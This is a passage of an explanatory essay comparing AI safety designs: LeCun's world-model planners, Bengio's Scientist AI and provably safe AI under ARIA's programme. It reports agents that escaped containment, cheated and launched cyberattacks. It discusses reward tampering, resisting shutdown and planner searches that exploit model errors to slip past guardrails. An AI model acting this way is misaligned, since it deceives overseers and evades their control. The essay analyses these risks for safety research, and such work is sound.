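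1. Draw several hundred random action sequences from a bell curve.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and calculate its energy.
3. Fit a new bell curve to the sequences with the lowest energies.
4. Repeat this several times and take the mean of the last curve as the plan.
5. Carry out the first action, take a new image and plan again.

In one test, the energy was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres, but the correct movement was about 10. The direction was right, and replanning can correct the error in distance.

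Assran and colleagues trained the action predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. They then tested it on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted for planning. The table gives success rates:

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
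|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though it tried ten times as many action sequences. But each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so a single trial changes the score for that task by 10 percentage points. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot images of two intermediate stages and fixed how many steps it spent on each. The results show that planning with abstract representations can work for short movements in an unfamiliar room, but not that the model can break a long task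 into stages by itself.

### When the world differs from the training data

In May 2026, LeCun and his collaborators published a theoretical case for JEPA and a test that exposed its weaknesses. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when an encoder recovers the real variables behind an image, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Suppose these variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of ρ between two related views. Any feature the encoder learns can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance. The feature's correlation between the views is then

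w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one has only 0.81. LeJEPA's training favours the highest correlation, so the best encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. Planning with its representation gives the same result as planning with the true variables, as long as rotation doesn't affect the planning objective. Klindt and colleagues prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables guarantee this linear recovery.

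Real behaviour often isn't Gaussian. For a simulated arm with two joints, the overall measure of linear recovery reached 0.95 out of 1 with joint angles sampled from a Gaussian distribution, but never exceeded 0.5 on data from an arm carrying out tasks. The theory also covers only the representation of states, so a planner still has to learn what its actions do.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested three world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. They changed one feature of the scene at a time and measured how often planning succeeded:

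| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter JEPA from March 2026, solved 94% of problems in the ordinary version of Push-T, but fewer when the background colour changed. The colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so the model had not learned to separate physics from appearance.

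Maes and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error is a poor predictor of whether its plan will succeed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for JEPA models. A developer therefore can't show that a planner is reliable just by measuring how accurately it predicts recorded data.

LeCun's group at New York University has since tried to make these models adapt. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the world model during planning, using the results of the agent's earlier actions. This raised success rates in tests where the researchers changed the shapes of objects, the lighting or the physics. But a model that keeps changing after its release is harder to test in advance.

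These are small research systems. LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but still had no product in early June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

### Can a planner get around its guardrails?

A guardrail in this design applies to the states the world model predicts, so a wrong prediction can let a dangerous plan through. Searching through many plans makes this more likely. Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 20 centimetres from a person, and the planner considers 300 plans that would each bring it to 15 centimetres. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, each plan has a 0.6% chance of appearing safe, and the chance that at least one does is about 85%. If that happens and the planner has no better option, it will choose a plan that breaks the rule.

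Tian, Wen and Li measured this effect on ordinary tasks in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026). In one task, an agent using DINO-WM as its world model had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The longer search had replaced plans that worked with plans that only scored better under the model.

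In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on the door task only to 52% and lowered it on two other tasks.

An overseer could not reliably spot the bad plans from the model's predictions. On the door task, the predicted cost was no better than chance at separating plans that had gone wrong from plans that still worked. The final states predicted for the failing plans also looked realistic. This weakens one of the design's main safety advantages, because a person who inspected a failing plan's predicted future would usually see the robot reach its goal.

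Tian and colleagues found a partial remedy. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match the estimate. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across their tests. Part of the original problem came from incorrect position labels in the training data, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%. These experiments measured failed tasks in simulators, not broken safety rules, but a guardrail that relies on the same predictions would be subject to the same errors.

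Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to decide what the cost function should measure. If the table-clearing robot's cost is the number of dirty plates its camera can see, covering them with a cloth lowers the cost as much as washing them. Developers can add a rule against cloths, but a stronger search will find more loopholes. For many objectives, the predicted cost is also higher if someone switches the agent off before it finishes, so the search would favour plans that prevent a shutdown unless the cost function accounts for this. Nobody has shown how to write a cost function that rules out such behaviour in a highly capable agent.

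Guardrails also have to refer to things the world model represents. Under Klindt and colleagues' theorem, the model recovers the true variables only up to a rotation, so an engineer would still need labelled examples to find which direction in the representation corresponds to, say, speed. Speed is at least measurable, whereas a rule against harming or deceiving people would probably need another learned network to recognise violations, and that network could make mistakes too.

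LeCun replies that this is an engineering problem. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares AI safety to aircraft safety and considers major harm extremely unlikely if developers design the systems properly. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, since engineers can test guardrails and improve them after failures. But aircraft are safe because of well-understood physics, decades of testing and accident investigations. Learned world models don't yet have a comparable record, and some fail when the background changes colour.

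Researchers could get much better evidence by giving a planner and a language-model agent the same tasks and rules, then counting how often each breaks a rule. The language-model agent should have guardrails too, such as a separate program that blocks forbidden commands. LeCun's claim would gain strong support if the planner broke fewer rules in unfamiliar conditions, if longer searches didn't increase violations, and if it obeyed new rules without retraining. No test of this kind appears to have been published. The V-JEPA 2 experiments measured only whether the robot completed its tasks.

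### Are language models a dead end?

Digital Watch reports that LeCun accepts that language models are useful but calls them a dead end as a route to superintelligence. In a keynote that Leiphone published in September 2026 as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he acknowledged that AI can write code and win mathematics competitions, but pointed out that there is still no general household robot or fully self-driving car. He advised researchers to stop working on large language models.

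One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as all public text contains, which he estimates at about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, which he says each carry about one byte a second. At 11 waking hours a day, that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in four years. The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because most of a child's visual input repeats what was visible a moment before, while text condenses what many people have learned. Developers can also train language models on images and video, so the limits of text don't necessarily limit the transformer.

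Results from 2026 contradict the stronger versions of LeCun's claim. Tech Times reports that he has said language models can't truly reason or plan, but Gemma 4, which can run on a single chip, solved most of the AIME 2026 problems. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks quickly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, where every puzzle has a new rule. Gemini's score may overstate how quickly it learns, because developers can train on similar puzzles.

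These results provide little evidence about physical skills, where LeCun's criticism is strongest. But world models haven't mastered those skills either. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts.

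## Would an AI that only predicts be safer than one that acts?

LeCun's agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so a small error in its world model can change which plan it picks. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design called Scientist AI, in which the central network only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and separate code determines what to do with the estimates. His Montréal nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it.

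### Goals that nobody asked for

In recent incidents, AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that both stages of training may have contributed. In pre-training, a model imitates text by people who were pursuing goals, so it also learns behaviour that serves those goals. Training by reward then encourages flattery, because human raters often score it above an accurate but unwelcome answer.

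Bengio thinks both stages could also produce self-preservation. People write a great deal about survival and control, and a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, as with LeCun's planner. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for a system that behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, not established causes of the incidents.

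Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a more extreme case. They compare it to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, can take the fish from its trainer. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so a system able to overwrite that number could get a perfect score without doing any task. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Under certain assumptions, such tampering is the best strategy for an agent that maximises its long-term reward. But a trained network may only repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned reward, without treating the reward itself as a goal. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence only of weak forms of tampering, in situations that researchers had engineered.

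### Averaging over explanations

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each theory's weight is proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

so short theories that make the data probable count most. The resulting probabilities are called the Bayesian posterior.

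Suppose two theories could explain how a new drug works. The first is 3 bits shorter, which multiplies its weight by 8, but the second makes the observed data 4 times as probable. Their weights are then 2/3 and 1/3. If the chance of serious harm is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second, the weighted average is 14%. A system that kept only the first theory would report 1%. Ordinary training can settle on one explanation even when others fit the data equally well, so averaging is safer when a less likely but still plausible theory predicts a disaster.

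One objection is that an exact average takes too much computation. If an answer depends on 30 unknown yes-or-no conditions, the average covers more than a billion combinations. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network to approximate it, so that most of the computation happens once, during training. They expect more computation to bring the answers closer to the posterior. But the network can omit a good theory entirely, and its output won't show that anything is missing. They suggest supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would at least prevent the system from omitting ideas people have already had.

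By 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on theories about particular domains. These theories were short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI models to generate. The trials show that the approach can work on small problems, but not that it can produce a general model of the world affordably.

### Separating claims from facts

A language model learns what people write, including mistakes and lies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, LawZero, July 2026) proposes rewriting the training data to separate "someone said X" from "X is true". For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset would record that the society published this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven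 statements would appear as plain facts.

For every recorded claim X, training must also include "X is true" as a possible explanation of why someone made the claim. The system never observes whether most such statements are true, so it has to estimate their probability. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" Suppose X starts with a 50% probability, and a source would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The assertion raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

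A second network, called the Explainer, proposes small sets of statements that could help answer a question. The main network, called the Predictor, estimates their probabilities, and the system averages the results over several sets. This reduces the computation needed for averaging, but a small sample can miss a danger. If 5% of the Explainer's proposals reveal a hazard, ten independent draws will all miss it 60% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it 0.6% of the time.

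The Predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people believe X", and the format alone can't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues reply that the truth of X would usually explain more of the data, because one fact can account for measurements, translations and claims by many different people. They treat this as an assumption that developers need to test. It is most convincing where the data include many measurements. On a question such as what someone intended, the data may contain little that distinguishes the truth from a common opinion.

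The network may also contain knowledge that it can't express as a statement. According to a summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but claims that it won't lie. ELK, short for "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what a person would say.

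Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to work with the same architectures as today's language models, so it could be a transformer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio said that his approach changes only the training objective and the way developers process the data. In principle, the Predictor could even do a language model's job if someone asked it for the probability that the next token in a document is *York*, and did the same for every other token. But the full design excludes starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, so LawZero would have to train the Predictor from scratch.

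### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces flattery and unintended goals to training that makes models "care" about the effects of their own answers. The 2026 design therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once released. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the network by their accuracy in use.

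Even rewarding a system for accuracy can be dangerous. Suppose it publishes a forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors ignore it and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they panic and the chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would therefore both be correct, because each would match the chance of a run after its publication. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would therefore learn to publish 95%, making a run much more likely.

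Consequence-invariant training uses a fixed dataset, and its loss is zero only if every answer matches the Bayesian posterior. The Predictor still learns what its answers would cause. A publishable forecast q should satisfy

q = P(run | do(publish q))

where "do" means that someone brings about the publication, as opposed to observing it. Merely observing a forecast of 95% might suggest that the bank was already in trouble, but publishing one can't change the bank's past.

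Both 10% and 95% satisfy the equation, and the Predictor's training favours neither. The surrounding code chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If a low forecast left the risk at 90% and a high one prompted a rescue that cut it to 10%, every forecast would be wrong once published, and the code could release the one with the smallest mismatch.

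Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. If two possible futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels must not change how training treats the Predictor. To show what this symmetry would mean for a finished predictor, they use the example of a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where published forecasts can influence the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the number towards +5 when it is positive must pull it towards −5 when it is negative, so it can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point.

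It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 in the same place. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyse. It is hard to say what the equally likely mirror image of a cyberattack would be. The plain rule against rewarding consequences is therefore easier to apply than the mathematical version, and Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out exactly how the two relate.

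### The Predictor as a guardrail

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. In the 2025 version, the guardrail works in three steps:

1. It generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The 2026 version compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a harm that people have specified. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 95% would raise the log-odds from −2.20 to 2.94, an increase of 5.14. Publishing a forecast of 10% wouldn't raise them. With a limit of 0.5 on the increase, the guardrail would withhold the first forecast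 and allow the second.

This comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option, which isn't true of a system that is already flying an aircraft or treating a patient. Small increases in risk can also add up. If 50 answers each add a further 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%, even though every answer is well below the limit. A deployed system would need a limit on the whole series of answers as well as on each one.

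An agent that proposes enough dangerous actions will probably find one that the guardrail wrongly approves, which is the same problem that undermined LeCun's planners. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wanted the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks and to spend extra computation on suspicious requests. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate attacks of this kind.

### What does the safety theorem prove?

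Even if the Bayesian posterior is safe, a trained network only approximates it. The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. The theorem states that

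P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define the two numbers by sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

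The proof is that the dangerous share after training is at most C × R within every band, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The bound's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

The case for a small R is that some harms require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users before it allowed a large-scale harm. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to convey scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single network's errors could be correlated. A network that consistently underestimates the danger of flattery could make the same mistake in all 10,000 cases, so the true probability could be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

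The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if a property that lowers the loss also tends to make a network dangerous. The paper gives reasons to think this effect is limited, but it does not report a measured value of C.

Neither number can be calculated directly. R is especially hard to estimate because the theorem compares trained networks with random ones that happen to have the same loss, and a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The theorem is useful because it identifies what developers would need to show, but it is not yet evidence that a trained Predictor would be safe.

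Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so its answers will be safe if the posterior's answers are safe behind the guardrail. This argument does not depend on C or R, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, which no real network has.

Both arguments measure danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data don't reveal a hazard. LawZero (2026) announced that the result means there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim is stronger than the theorem, although LawZero acknowledges in the same announcement that the argument depends on assumptions and does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

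### Turning the Predictor into an agent

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as consisting of intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the ability to affect the world. The design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. But a user could restore them with a short program that asks the Predictor what a skilled agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The whole system would then behave as if it had a goal, even though the Predictor had none of its own.

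Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025. They proposed using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, and said that technical measures would need support from laws and treaties. This is a reasonable answer for a company that runs the system on its own computers and controls access to it, but a much weaker one if someone obtains the network's parameters, because they can remove the guardrail.

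Some critics think the Predictor might develop goals even without such a program. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could then have the same effect as persistent goals.

The 2025 paper proposes several defences. The Predictor has no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a plan. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, so that the answer can't be chosen for its effects. Such a question has to be consistent with the data. A conditional probability is

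P(Y | X) = P(X and Y)/P(X)

and if X is impossible, this becomes 0/0 and any answer fits, which would leave room for a hidden preference to decide. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject these questions.

They also argue that theories with hidden goals would receive little weight because describing the goals makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits divide a theory's initial weight by 1,024. But this penalty applies to the theories the system considers, not to the network that evaluates them, so the argument is a weak reply to the concern that the network itself could develop something like a goal.

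LawZero is also working on its own agents. The design outlined in 2026 puts the goals and the rules for choosing actions in ordinary code that people can audit. An untrusted AI model can propose actions, and the Predictor estimates their risks before the code carries any out. This makes the goals easier to inspect than those of an agent trained by reward. But the safety theorem covers only the Predictor, so such an agent would need a separate safety argument.

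### Could it match a trained agent?

Bengio and colleagues think much useful work, including scientific research, doesn't need an agent trained by reward. A Scientist AI could choose experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it provides no information about which is right. If one predicts "yes" with certainty and the other "no", the result provides 1 bit of information, which is enough to settle the question. People could then carry out the chosen experiment and add the result to the dataset.

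The 2026 design also lets the Predictor use searches, simulations and other tools, as long as training never rewards it for how using them affects the world. If another trained component chooses the tools, its success should be judged by whether the Predictor's answers get closer to the posterior.

This restriction probably makes the system less capable. Companies train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding them for success, which teaches them to recover from errors and to use unfamiliar software. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of training for the Predictor. Planning in the surrounding code could make up for some of the lost ability, but it would need many calls to the Predictor, and each call may average over several explanations. If the system instead relies on a conventional agent to propose actions, it keeps more of that agent's ability but also has to guard against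 the agent's goals.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it can't show how large the cost is, but it proposes several tests. Researchers could ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or a fact, and check that the answers stay the same after paraphrasing or translation. They could also fine-tune an existing language model with LawZero's data format and objective. Bengio and colleagues wouldn't use such a model as the final Predictor, but comparing it with the original could show whether the new training improves honesty and reasoning, without the expense of training a large network from scratch.

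## Can an AI be built so that its behaviour can be proved or read?

The guardrail in Bengio's design relies on a trained network to estimate risks, and nobody yet knows how often that network would be wrong. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that an AI system stays within stated limits. Others want to build systems from parts that people can read.

### World model, specification and verifier

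Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Bengio is one of the co-authors. The guarantee depends on three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
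- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. They suggest that an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure, and other drivers may behave differently once they get used to such cars.

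They grade each part on a scale, from which the table gives examples:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
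| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated attacks that make use of the AI's internal states | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

By this standard, the learned simulators in LeCun's planners are weak world models, however well they predict. A specification also differs from LeCun's cost function in that an AI must be able to satisfy the specification completely. Once a plan does so, searching longer for loopholes brings no benefit.

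### Proving that a tank stays within its limits

A water tank shows what such a proof involves. Let h be the water level in metres at the start of a minute. During the minute, a pump adds u and customers draw d:

h ← h + u − d

The pump can add between 0 and 0.3 metres, and customers draw between 0 and 0.2. A sensor gives a reading r within 0.1 metres of the true level, h. These statements are the world model. The specification is that h must always stay between 1 and 9 metres.

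A neural network proposes a value of u each minute. A monitor accepts the proposal only if r + u is between 1.3 and 8.9. If the sum is higher, a simple backup controller turns the pump off, and if it is lower, the backup runs the pump at full power. Suppose the level is within its limits at the start of a minute. There are three cases:

1. **The monitor accepts the proposal.** The new level is at most r + 0.1 + u, which can't exceed 9. It is at least r − 0.1 + u − 0.2, which can't be below 1.
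2. **The sum is too high.** With the pump off, the level can't rise. Since u is at most 0.3, the level was above 8.5, and it falls by at most 0.2.
3. **The sum is too low.** The pump adds 0.3 and customers draw at most 0.2, so the level rises. It was below 1.4, so it can't pass 1.7.

The level is therefore still within its limits a minute later and, by the same argument, at every later minute. The proof doesn't depend on anything inside the network, so it would also hold if the network were replaced by a transformer with a trillion parameters or a random number generator. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme that she directs, Ammann describes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup for infrastructure such as power grids.

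But the proof does depend on the tank. It assumes that the pump responds to commands, that water flows steadily within each minute, that the software runs on time and that nothing else adds or removes water. If a burst pipe drains half a metre a minute, the level falls from 5 metres to 1 in 20 minutes even with the pump at full power. If the sensor sticks at 5 metres, the monitor accepts every proposal, and the network can make the tank overflow. The specification covers only the water level, so a network that switches the pump between off and full power every minute may wear it out without breaking the rule.

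Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to take such doubts into account. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof for n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula has the same form as LeCun's for errors in language models, but it gives a lower limit. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a year is only 59% if ε is one in a million, and 99.95% if ε is one in a billion. Even for a tank, a strong guarantee therefore requires very good evidence about pipes, pumps and sensors, which has to come from engineering and measurement.

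A power grid has too many interacting variables for a proof by cases. Engineers can sometimes instead use a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that works like stored energy. If V falls at every step until the system reaches its normal state, the system is stable. For example, if a controller halves the deviation x from the correct frequency at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. For complicated systems nobody can write down a suitable V by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent V and then check mathematically that V falls from every relevant state. Ammann expects this to help because checking a candidate takes far less work than finding one.

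### ARIA changes its plan

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out the original idea of using advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

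ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory teams working towards a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. Nine more teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The machine-learning part never got past its preparatory phase. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled this part and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of these abilities anyway.

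ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped its planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its main page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the programme changed direction because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

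With these changes, ARIA is no longer testing the most ambitious claim, that a gatekeeper could make a powerful general AI safe to use in the physical world. The changes don't refute the mathematics. The programme is now mainly about whether AI can help people prove things about software and hardware. Physical systems remain a later aim, and at least one current project is about containing AI agents.

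As of early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its security properties, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. This is a good test because the independent group also looks for attacks that the proofs left out. ARIA has not yet reported results from it. An earlier team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, but ARIA doesn't report a deployed controller with a safety proof.

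### Why it is hard to prove more

The tank's specification takes one line, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm would have loopholes, as the count of dirty plates did in the table-clearing example.

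Their own examples show how large this gap is, because they describe what a guarantee would need without supplying it. For a household robot, the specification includes making sure that no human comes to harm, and for a medical system, the world model is a model of the human body.

They reply in part that many useful specifications are narrower. Engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They can also state a rule for a whole system when they can't state one for its parts. For example, they can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian.

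A world model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, as the tank model did with customers' demand. The proof must then hold for the whole range, which makes it more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If customers could draw 0.4 metres a minute from a tank whose pump adds 0.3, no controller could be proved safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI's knowledge could be accurate and still exist only as parameters that nobody can audit. Their more convincing argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. For example, an engineer who reads the tank proof can see that it depends on the sensor, and so knows that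 a second sensor is needed.

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on how well proofs work in practice. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that ran from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break formally verified flight software, including software for a manned helicopter. But attackers have defeated some other verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. ARIA cites estimates that 60 to 70% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from those that rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers. Even perfect proofs about code would do little to prevent these attacks.

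The main practical obstacle has been the labour that proofs require. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

Language models are making it much easier to prove programs correct. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. For each one, ordinary language models had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models don't have to be trustworthy, because a small program checks each proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines.

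A proof can be easy to produce and still establish too little. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. But a program that copied every file without compressing it would also satisfy that property. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system remains hard. People will therefore probably spend less time finding proofs and more time deciding what to prove.

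These successes also concern ordinary code rather than neural networks. A small network with 300 units that each switch on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider. Verification tools can rule out many of them at once, but no known method proves broad properties of a language model with billions of parameters. The realistic option for such models is to treat the network as untrusted and prove properties of the code around it.

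### Networks joined to explicit rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with symbols and rules that people can read. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is one of the clearest successes. A program uses fixed rules of geometry to derive everything it can from the known facts. If this doesn't prove the theorem, a small transformer suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. The full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the rule-based part alone solved 14.

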